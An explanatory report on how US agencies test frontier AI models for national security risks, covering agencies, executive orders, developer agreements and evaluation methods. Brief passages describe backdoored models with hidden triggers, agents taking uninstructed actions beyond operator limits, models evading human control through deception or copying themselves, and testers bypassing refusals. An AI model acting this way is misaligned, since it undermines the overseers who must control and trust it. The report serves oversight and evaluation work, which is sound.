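# Government national security testing of frontier AI models

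## What makes an AI model a national security matter?

Public agencies run national security tests on AI models to find out whether a powerful model could help someone attack a country, and whether that country's officials can depend on it. American agencies have done this since 2023. They test some models before release and others after, and they keep some of the results secret.

An AI model of this kind is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers by training, in which computers adjust them repeatedly until the model performs well on huge amounts of text, code and other data. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* reproduces the definition of a frontier model that US intelligence agencies use: "any general-purpose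 AI system near the cutting-edge of performance", judged by public benchmarks (fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule) or similar assessments.

Both parts of that definition create problems for a government. A "general-purpose" model is not built as a weapon, but the same model that drafts letters and tutors schoolchildren also finds flaws in software. "Near the cutting-edge" is relative to other models, so a model no longer fits the definition once rivals overtake it. It keeps its abilities, however, and can be as useful to an attacker two years after its release as it was on the first day.

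In late September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the change as the start of an era. But as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, SI covers whatever US law already defines as AI. The use of "Super Intelligence" in an agency's title therefore does not imply that machines have surpassed people.

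### The American agencies

Six bodies do most of the work or hold the powers that matter to it.

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, develops measurements and technical standards. Its AI testing centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and took its present name, NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026. It runs unclassified evaluations and signs voluntary agreements with developers.
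- The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, collects foreign signals intelligence and works on cybersecurity. Its AI Security Center now goes by the name Super Intelligence Security Center, as NSA (2026) announcements show.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water.
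- The National Nuclear Security Administration, in the Energy Department, maintains the US nuclear stockpile and has the secret knowledge needed to judge whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Commerce Department, licenses exports of goods and technology that have military as well as civilian uses.
- The Department of War is the Defense Department. The newer name is a "secondary designation" that Trump introduced by executive order in September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

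Experts from several of these bodies meet in the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which NIST's centre has chaired since November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members: the Defense Department with the NSA, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, Homeland Security with CISA, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

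### Five separate worries

The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026), describes the problem only in general terms, stating that advanced AI capabilities "introduce new national security considerations". Other official papers identify at least five specific concerns. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) separates attacks on AI systems from harms caused by misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. These distinctions matter because a test designed for one concern reveals little about the others.

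The most familiar risk is misuse, in which someone with bad intentions gets the model's help to break into computers or make a weapon. NIST's centre concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, while the TRAINS agencies add nuclear and radiological security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. A model that recites dangerous facts may change little if the same facts are in any university library. An evaluator can therefore give two groups of people with similar skills the same task (say, planning a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles a dangerous one) and let only one group use the model. The gap between their results is called uplift. In November 2026 NIST's centre asked for public comment on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, its draft guidance for measuring it. Evaluators can also look for misuse risk with benchmarks.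 FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, which the company Scale AI intends to help agencies judge a model's risk in chemistry.

Assessing the risk of theft requires testing the company that owns the model. A spy might copy the file of weights. A competitor might send the model a huge number of questions and train a cheaper model on the answers, which is known as distillation. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI in defence and intelligence, Trump told the NSA and three other parts of government to form partnerships with willing companies against such threats, including "malicious distillation attacks". The partnerships may involve vetting staff, securing data centres and joint red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. A red team might try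 to carry the weights out of the building, or check whether anyone notices a surge in suspicious queries. The model's knowledge of chemistry affects how much a theft would matter, but not whether the red team succeeds.

Once soldiers and analysts use a model, its failures also become a security matter. In the same memorandum, the White House told agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system on which American forces depend, a rule that covers the system's supplier. The memorandum defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions", and controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. To test reliability, an evaluator might run the same translation task hundreds of times with noisy or incomplete input and count the errors. Sabotage is harder to rule out because a model may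 contain a backdoor, a hidden change that makes it behave differently when a particular trigger appears. A tester who does not know the trigger can try thousands of inputs without finding it.

A model may also cause harm when nobody has attacked it or asked it to. Many systems now run as agents, with software that lets the model take actions such as running programs or sending messages. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses the term "control incident" for cases where an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. To test for this, an evaluator can put an agent in a sealed copy of a computer network, give it an ordinary task and a clear boundary, and record whether it stays within that boundary.

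AI models also matter to national security because a country whose agencies have better models than its rivals may spy, plan and fight better. NSPM-11 sets the goal of a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. One task of NIST's centre is to assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems and the state of the competition between them. To do this, evaluators run American and foreign models on the same problems under the same conditions and compare the scores. A high score on a hacking benchmark counts as an advantage in this comparison if the model is American and the NSA can use it, although the same score would be a warning in a misuse test.

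### What the testers' words mean

People in the field use "testing" and "evaluation" almost interchangeably, but NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a proposed standard draws a useful distinction. Evaluation covers any documented way of determining whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria. Testing is one of many evaluation methods. It uses a strictly specified, repeatable procedure to measure something, such as how many questions in a fixed set a model answers correctly. Interviewing analysts who have worked with a model for a month would be evaluation but not testing.

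Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals. Suppose the Army orders a translation model and specifies 95% accuracy on news articles. Verification tests whether the model meets that specification. Validation tests whether it works for the people who will use it. A model that passes verification could still fail validation, for instance because its users need to translate radio chatter full of slang. Validation in this sense requires knowledge of the users and the setting.

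Dangerous capabilities have no customer whose needs the product must meet, so "validation" takes on a second meaning, checking the test itself. A written virology exam may be perfectly repeatable without showing whether a model that gets top marks could guide a beginner through laboratory work. NIST treats this as a question of an approach's validity, and cautions that results for AI are often probabilistic and hold only for a time. In January 2026, NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". That August, with *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), NIST was still asking the public how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

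Testers also need to distinguish a model's capability from its safeguards. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that keep it from giving dangerous help to an ordinary user. If a chatbot refuses to write a program that breaks into a bank's computers, the refusal is evidence about its safeguards but almost no evidence about whether the model could write the program. Testers therefore try to prevent refusals when they measure capability. To test safeguards, they act as a determined user trying to get past them.

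Whether capability or safeguard test results matter more depends on who has the model. Strong safeguards considerably lower the risk from a model that people can use only through the developer's website. But someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing. The same is true of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download and alter. In both cases, capability is the better guide to what could go wrong.

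### Why the same skill counts as defence and attack

Governments have long controlled "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Congressional Research Service compares Executive Order 14409's treatment of advanced AI to the handling of the sensors, lasers and avionics covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about forty countries coordinate their export controls. The comparison is useful but limited. A regulator can describe a laser by its power and wavelength, and set the limit above what most civilian buyers need. Missiles are even easier to regulate because they have few peaceful uses.

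An AI model that is good at finding and triggering software flaws helps both defenders and attackers, because their work begins with the same steps. Both first have to find the mistake in the code, and then usually write an input that triggers it, to prove that the flaw is real. The defender then writes a repair, known as a patch, while the attacker uses the input against a machine whose owner has not yet installed the patch.

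Executive Order 14409 addresses both defensive and criminal uses of AI for hacking. One section sets up a clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities, confirm them and distribute patches. Another tells the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The legal difference between the two activities is whether the user has permission to enter the machine, which no benchmark of the model can measure. Some skills, such as staying hidden inside someone else's network, are more useful for attack, but security firms practise even these when clients hire them to stage a break-in. A government that sorts models by hacking skill will therefore also flag the best defensive tools, so much of the policy question is who should get access and how early.

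### What an executive order can do

Most of the American system rests on executive orders and presidential memoranda, so its strength depends on what a president can do without an act of Congress. A president can use these documents to direct the executive branch. Trump can tell the NSA to build a classified benchmark or the Treasury to convene a working group, and officials must comply within the limits of existing law. Binding a private company is harder because, as Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, an order has legal effect only if its authority comes from the Constitution or from Congress.

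The leading case shows that an appeal to national security does not make up for missing legal authority. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills so that a strike would not stop production. The Supreme Court struck the order down in 1952 because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised it. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the standard guide to the limits of presidential power. Under it, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants. The courts still enforce these limits. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a 1977 emergency powers law did not allow Trump to impose tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency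 Power Tariffs*).

An executive order can bind companies where Congress has delegated the power to do so. Richards gives the example of the Defense Production Act, under which a president can require firms to prioritise defence contracts. Executive Order 14409 cites no such statute for its pre-release review of models. Participation is voluntary for developers, and the order states that the review section does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. That statement does not affect any powers agencies already have under other laws. Congress could make testing compulsory, and the Congressional Research Service points to a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would do so for certain models.

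The renaming of AI is a small but clear example of what an order can and cannot do. It bound federal agencies, though Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both the old and new terms still in use on their websites. It could not change the definition in the US Code, so Trump asked his science adviser to draft a new one for Congress to consider. California's governor told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would too.

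An executive order also cannot create funding, so Executive Order 14409 depends on money from Congress. The Congressional Research Service noted in July 2026 that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for the vulnerability clearinghouse for the coming fiscal year. A later president can generally cancel an order with a signature. Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order, signed in October 2023, on his first day back in office in January 2025. NSPM-11 replaced a Biden memorandum on AI and national security, and Trump's successor can replace NSPM-11 in the same way.

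## How did the US government begin testing frontier models?

The US government at first left the testing of frontier models to the companies that built them. In May 2023, President Biden and Vice President Harris met with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. On July 21, those four companies and three others (Amazon, Inflection and Meta) promised to test their systems before release, partly with the help of independent experts. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) also records a promise to protect the weights of unreleased models from hackers and disloyal employees.

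The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which contains the full text of the promises, covers most of the subjects that government evaluators later took up. The companies' red teams were to examine whether a model made biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to develop, whether it could find and exploit software flaws, what it could do with tools and physical equipment, and whether it could copy itself. The companies agreed to publish their safety evaluations for each significant new model, except for details that would be irresponsible to disclose, and to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments.

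The commitments on particular models covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. Nobody in government was responsible for checking the results either. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), an Associated Press story published by PBS, noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on the same issues came into force.

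### Executive Order 14110 and the duty to report

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It went beyond the July promises by requiring some developers to tell the government what they were building and what their own tests had found.

The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) called these models "dual-use foundation models" and defined them as having at least tens of billions of parameters, learning from broad data and working across many contexts. They also had to perform very well, or be easy to modify to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples were helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition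 even if its developer had added safeguards to block dangerous uses.

A developer cannot be sure before training whether a model will turn out that way. Computing power is easier to predict, so the order used it as a stand-in until the Commerce Department could write better criteria. According to the Federal Register (2023), the reporting duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second in one data centre. A cluster running at that speed would take about twelve days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

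A developer above the threshold had to report:

- its current and planned training work, and how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them
- how the model performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to improve the results.

NIST was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and the use of software to influence events. A company that had run no such tests had nothing to report. The reporting section did not give officials access to the model or block a release on the basis of test results.

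The duty to report safety test results rested mainly on the Defense Production Act, as Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) explains. Collecting these results was far from the Korean War-era law's original purpose of securing wartime supplies, but the law gave the executive order a legal argument for binding companies.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reporting duty a standing regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) announced the proposal. Developers would report every quarter on their plans for the next six months, and the bureau would then send them follow-up questions. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* shows that the bureau kept the threshold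 of 10²⁶ operations for models but narrowed the rule for clusters to those with networks three times as fast as the order had specified. Trump revoked the underlying order about four months after the proposal.

Executive Order 14110 also started work on the government's own tests. Biden gave the Energy Department 270 days to plan tools for detecting whether a model's output might pose a nuclear, biological or chemical threat, or threaten critical infrastructure or energy security. He gave NIST the same time to produce guidelines for red-teaming and begin work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities. NIST released a draft on managing misuse risk on the day of the deadline, July 26, 2024.

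### The first agreements with developers

Vice President Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to a timeline by NIST (2024). The institute could not compel companies to do anything, so it needed developers' consent to access their models before release.

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to government testing on August 29, 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a memorandum of understanding with each company that set up a framework for the institute to access major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. It would also work with the companies on research into how to evaluate capabilities and reduce risks.

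The agreements mattered more for testing than the reporting duty did. Under the executive order, companies reported what they had found with their own methods. The agreements gave government scientists access to the models, so they could choose their own questions, try again when a first attempt failed, and check what the companies reported. But they had this access only as long as the companies were willing to provide it.

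### Who was to test for what

In October 2024, Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25, which divided the testing among agencies (White House, 2024). The memorandum made the AI Safety Institute the main point of contact for developers and put it in charge of unclassified testing before release. Other agencies were to build up classified testing in their own fields. Both kinds of testing were voluntary for the companies.

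| Risk | Unclassified testing | Classified testing | First deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | AI Safety Institute | NSA, through its AI Security Center | NSA able to test within 120 days |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department | Energy Department, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration | Able to test within 120 days; first evaluations within 180 |
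| Chemical and biological weapons | AI Safety Institute | Still to be planned by Energy, Homeland Security and the institute | Plan within 210 days; Energy pilot project within 270 |
| Models acting on their own | AI Safety Institute | None specified | Covered by the institute's first tests, within 180 days |

The institute's first task was to test at least two frontier models before their release, if the companies cooperated. It had 180 days to check whether the models could help with cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious actions autonomously, or automate the development of other models with these capabilities.

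Cybersecurity was the only field in which two agencies had clear testing jobs. The NSA had to develop "rapid systematic classified testing" of how much a misused model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The memorandum does not explain why the institute's unclassified tests would not be enough. A likely reason is that the NSA knows of attack methods and targets it cannot share with a civilian laboratory.

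Biden's instructions for nuclear risk were the most detailed. The Energy Department had to have secure facilities for both classified and unclassified tests, automated evaluations, and a way for human experts to question a model directly. It also had to have the technical and legal means to move a company's model into those facilities quickly. Its experts were to finish the first evaluations within 30 days of receiving a model. They had to test the model as received and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), which might reveal abilities the original version did not show.

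For chemical and biological weapons, the agencies first had to decide how to conduct classified testing, including which safeguards would keep anyone from mistaking an evaluation for work on an offensive weapon.

Any agency that tested a model had to share its results with the institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. If an agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, it would notify the developer mainly through the institute. The institute also had to report to the president at least once a year on its findings and on whether its methods were adequate. An agency that wanted a model for intelligence or military work evaluated for itself whether the model was good enough, and the institute had no say in that decision.

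The TRAINS Taskforce followed on November 20, 2024, and NIST presented it as a way to put the memorandum into practice. The memorandum had given each agency its own assignments, but in the taskforce the agencies' experts would jointly develop evaluation methods and benchmarks and conduct risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. This gave the institute, which had little classified information of its own, a regular way to draw on the knowledge of agencies with much more.

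The memorandum's testing deadlines were all at least 120 days away, by which time Biden would be out of office, so meeting them was up to Trump's officials. Neither the Commerce Department's June 2025 statement on the institute nor NIST's May 2026 announcement of new agreements indicates whether the NSA and the Energy Department met their deadlines.

### What survived the change of president

On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), along with 77 other actions on subjects from racial equity to refugees. For national security memoranda, he ordered only a review, with recommendations due in 45 days. Biden's Memorandum 25 formally remained in place until the White House replaced it in June 2026. In its fact sheet on the replacement, the White House said the old memorandum burdened agencies with "ideological mandates"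 and encouraged dependence on single vendors.

Trump immediately removed the compulsory part of Biden's system but left the directive on voluntary testing in place. It is less clear how closely officials followed that directive in the meantime. When NIST described the testing centre's instructions in May 2026, it cited the Commerce Secretary and Trump's AI Action Plan but did not mention the memorandum.

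On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI and gave it new instructions. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he attacked the earlier approach, complaining of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". But many of the tasks he gave CAISI were familiar. It would be the developers' main contact in government, make voluntary agreements with them, and lead unclassified evaluations of cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks.

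The 2024 memorandum had also asked the institute to address, where appropriate, risks to privacy, civil rights and freedom of expression. Lutnick's list did not include these risks or mention models acting autonomously, although his wording, "demonstrable risks, such as", allowed for risks beyond the three he named. He added the study of adversaries' AI systems, including a search for backdoors, and told CAISI to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

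Observers disagreed about how much had changed. *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvao, 2025) described a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie) presented the new centre as a continuation of the institute's core mission with support from both parties. Lutnick's task list supports MacKenzie's view on misuse testing, since the subjects and the voluntary method are nearly the same. Carvao is more convincing on the centre's purpose, since it now had to measure foreign competition and defend American companies against regulation as well as look for dangers in their products.

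The White House made a fuller case for testing in its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Trump had ordered the plan three days after taking office. His science adviser Michael Kratsios, his AI adviser David Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote it, according to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) argued that, because the United States leads in AI, the risks in American frontier models are a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon possess. This gives even a government that does not want to restrict its own companies a reason to test. If testing shows that an American model can help plan an attack on a power grid, officials learn something about the attacks that foreign models may make possible a year later.

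The plan recommended four lines of work on evaluation:

- CAISI should lead evaluations of frontier systems for national security risks, in partnership with the developers and with agencies that have expertise in cyber risks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.
- CAISI and national security agencies should look for vulnerabilities, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems, and compare those systems with American ones.
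- Federal agencies should make it a priority to recruit leading AI researchers.
- CAISI, security agencies and research institutions should build national security evaluations together and keep them up to date.

The first of these restored nuclear and radiological weapons, which Lutnick's list had left out, to the description of CAISI's partnerships. Like the Biden memorandum, the plan relied on other agencies for that expertise. It gave CAISI no power over developers. Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* points out that the centre cannot issue regulations, but that its findings could prompt action by agencies that can.

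### Mythos and the agreements of May 2026

Under both presidents, officials had mostly discussed testing as a step toward a model's release. In spring 2026, Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its ability to hack. MeriTalk reported in May that Anthropic had confirmed discussing the model with US officials.

Executive Order 14110 had listed automated cyberattacks as a possible danger in 2023, when it was still reasonable to treat them as a future problem. Now Anthropic, a leading developer, judged the danger serious enough to keep a finished model from most of its customers. Testing before release could therefore help decide whether the public should get a model at all and which defenders should have it first, as well as suggest improvements to its safeguards. Anthropic made its decision without a procedure, and government officials had none for making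 it either.

The administration's stance changed over the following weeks. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) contrasts the relatively free hand the administration first gave AI companies with the more cautious approach of two presidential directives in June. One of them, Executive Order 14409, created the present pre-release review. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in the Biden order that Trump had revoked.

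CAISI had widened its access to models before either directive appeared. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match its new instructions. The only public evidence that these agreements were a response to Mythos is their timing. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* does not mention the model.

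According to the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. The figure is hard to interpret because NIST counts post-release tests and other research along with pre-release tests. NIST also does not list the models, and several evaluations may have covered the same one. Even so, the figure shows that testing continued well beyond the two models that Biden had set as a first target.

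Developers also "frequently" gave CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, so evaluators did not have to get around refusals. The 2024 announcement had promised access to major new models but did not mention such versions.

By May 2026, a company's agreement with CAISI could cover classified as well as unclassified testing. Under the 2024 memorandum, the institute had led unclassified testing and left classified tests to other agencies, and Lutnick had also assigned CAISI unclassified evaluations. Evaluators from other agencies may take part in the testing, and they regularly give feedback through TRAINS, which Trump's officials had kept and enlarged. NIST does not specify which agency runs the classified tests or what happens if one reveals a serious danger.

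Government testers had much closer access to some models than Executive Order 14110 had given them, but they had no general right to that access. The 2023 order would have required reports from any developer above the computing threshold. The 2024 and 2026 announcements name five companies with agreements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Amazon, Inflection and Meta, which all joined the White House commitments in 2023, are not among them.

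## How is a model tested for dangerous capabilities, and what does a score show?

Evaluators test a broad fear, such as "this model could help criminals", by giving the model specific tasks that it completes or fails. Agencies follow similar steps. They decide which threat worries them, choose tasks, obtain the model, try to get its best performance and score the results. Then they compare the score with what people can do and with a threshold.

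Two sets of voluntary guidance from 2026 describe how to evaluate models with automated tests. NIST's January draft, written for technical staff, covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July. That guidance does not cover how to interpret results, which is the hardest part for a government.

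### Stating the threat

Suppose a government worries that a criminal gang with ordinary computer skills could use a model to shut down a regional water company. The gang would have to find a flaw in some software, use it to get into one machine, move from there to the machines that run the pumps, and avoid getting caught. A model may be good at one of these and poor at another, so "skill at hacking" is too vague to test. NAAIMES therefore advises evaluators to define exactly what they want to measure and to measure its components separately.

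*Declare and Justify* (2024) sets out three assumptions behind a claim that a model falls below a danger threshold: the evaluators thought of all the important threats, their tasks are good stand-ins for the real thing, and they drew out the model's full ability. The first assumption is easy to get wrong. For example, if a gang's best way to attack a water company is to phone an employee and pose as the IT department, a low score on tests involving software flaws gives little assurance that the company is safe.

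### Five kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest kind of test. The model answers multiple-choice or open questions, and a program or a second AI model grades the answers. A good score is evidence only of knowledge. NAAIMES warns that automation favours testing abilities that a machine can easily score, and recommends checking automated grades against human judgement on a sample of answers.

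In hands-on agent tasks, the model gets tools such as a command line and must use them to complete the work itself. The usual format in cybersecurity is "capture the flag", in which testers hide a string of characters in a simulated computer system and the model can read it only by breaking in. The scoring leaves little room for dispute because the model either produces the string or does not. But the testers have planted a flaw in the system, whereas a real attacker may spend weeks on a system that has no usable flaw.

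Evaluators use simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can string such steps together. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two ranges, one requiring a 32-step attack on a corporate network and the other a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Results on short tasks can be a poor guide to results on long ones. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), when the security company Irregular tested Reflection's model Beam, its average success rates were 43% to 60% across categories of individual tasks, but it completed none of the end-to-end scenarios. Irregular judged that Beam could give skilled operators limited help with narrow tasks but did not materially change the threat.

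In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model without a fixed list of tasks, following up on anything promising and changing tactics when something fails. This lets them find dangers for which nobody had written a question. Reflection's red-teaming of Beam took 1,500 hours with two outside firms and covered biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, hacking and several other kinds of harm. Finding a dangerous ability shows that it exists, but when experts find nothing, it is hard to know whether the model is harmless or they missed something, however many hours they spend. Results are also hard to compare between models, because the experts do something different each time.

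Only an uplift study directly measures how much a model changes what people can do. Evaluators randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model. Those without it, the control group, use whatever tools people would otherwise have, such as internet search. The result depends heavily on those tools. If the control group can use last year's chatbot, the study measures what the new model adds to the old one, which will probably be less than it adds to a search engine.

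Uplift studies need many volunteers. In a hypothetical study with 20 people in each group, nine succeed with the model and five without it. The difference is 20 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about minus 9 to plus 49, so the model might nearly triple the success rate or have no effect. Recruiting hundreds of people with the right background takes time, and developers may release a better model before the study ends.

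### Getting the model to do its best

Evaluators can send their tasks to the developer's servers or run the model on their own machines. To test capabilities, they also need a version of the model with its safeguards off. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists refusals that count as failures among the reasons why scores understate ability. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled, which its *Incident Report* calls "deliberately permissive conditions". NAAIMES asks evaluators to record whether they left the safeguards on, and why.

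A model may also perform badly for technical reasons. Whoever hosts it may have compressed it to save money or set it up incorrectly. Testers can check for this by first running a few tasks and comparing the scores with the developer's own.

The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as better prompts, access to tools, picking the best of several answers, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. It cites earlier research suggesting that such techniques can improve a model about as much as using five to twenty times as much computing power in training. Testers who skip elicitation may declare a model harmless when a patient attacker could make it dangerous. How much elicitation is needed depends on the threat. A foreign intelligence service can use all of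 these techniques, while the gang in the water company example might manage only a few.

Elicitation can also inflate a score. If evaluators keep adjusting a prompt until the model solves a particular set of tasks, the prompt may work only on those tasks. NAAIMES therefore suggests dividing the tasks into three separate sets, with two to five tasks for early experiments, roughly 70% to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% kept unseen until the final run.

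### How the testing budget changes the verdict

Evaluators have to stop a model at some point, usually after it has used a set number of tokens, the short pieces of text that it reads and writes. This limit used to matter little because models got stuck early. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, reported that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. To illustrate the risk, AISI described a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens but might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a danger threshold. The larger budget was not expensive for an attacker, averaging about $10 per attempt and always staying below $60. Evaluators pay far more because they have to run many tasks several times each.

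AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of a cyber task by how long it would take a skilled person. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Long tasks use the most tokens, so a low token limit cuts off the work that would worry a government most.

More computing power raises scores on some tests much more than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much more computing power than usual on five benchmarks. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on very hard mathematics problems and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, but by only 0.3 points on a medical benchmark. In AISI's capture-the-flag tests, included in the same paper, all ten models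 were still improving at the 50-million-token limit, so their scores are minimum estimates.

A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of single attempts at breaking into a simulated server. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so it succeeds at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. If the government's threshold is 50%, the model is well below it with one attempt and above it with ten.

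The right figure depends on the attack. Ten attempts are a fair test if the attacker can try repeatedly unnoticed, and a single attempt is fairer if the first failure sets off an alarm. The calculation also holds only if the attempts are independent. A 10% average over many servers could instead mean that the model always breaks into one server in ten and never into the others, in which case ten attempts are no better than one. Evaluators can tell the two cases apart only if they keep the results for each task.

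An attacker must also be able to tell whether an attempt has worked. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose by 25 points if the models learned whether each answer was right and by 9 points if they did not. A hacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked, but someone following a model's instructions for growing a dangerous microbe may not find out for weeks, so extra attempts help them less.

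### Baselines, thresholds and statistical error

A score means little without a comparison. Ten per cent could be poor on a school quiz but alarming on tasks that most professionals fail. AISI compares models with PhD-level experts in biology and chemistry. Its cybersecurity tasks range from those for apprentices with less than a year's experience to those that typically need ten years or more. A fair baseline gives people the same instructions and tools as the model and an incentive to try hard, because unmotivated people may score lower and make the model look better by comparison.

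Suppose an agency decides that a model is dangerous if it can solve at least 60% of a certain kind of hacking task. It tests a model on 50 such tasks, and the model solves 31, or 62%. Those 50 tasks are only a sample of all the tasks the agency might have chosen, and a slightly different selection could easily have produced 28 or 34 successes. A standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 48% to 74%. The model's true success rate could be well below or well above 60%, so the test can't determine whether the model meets the agency's threshold.

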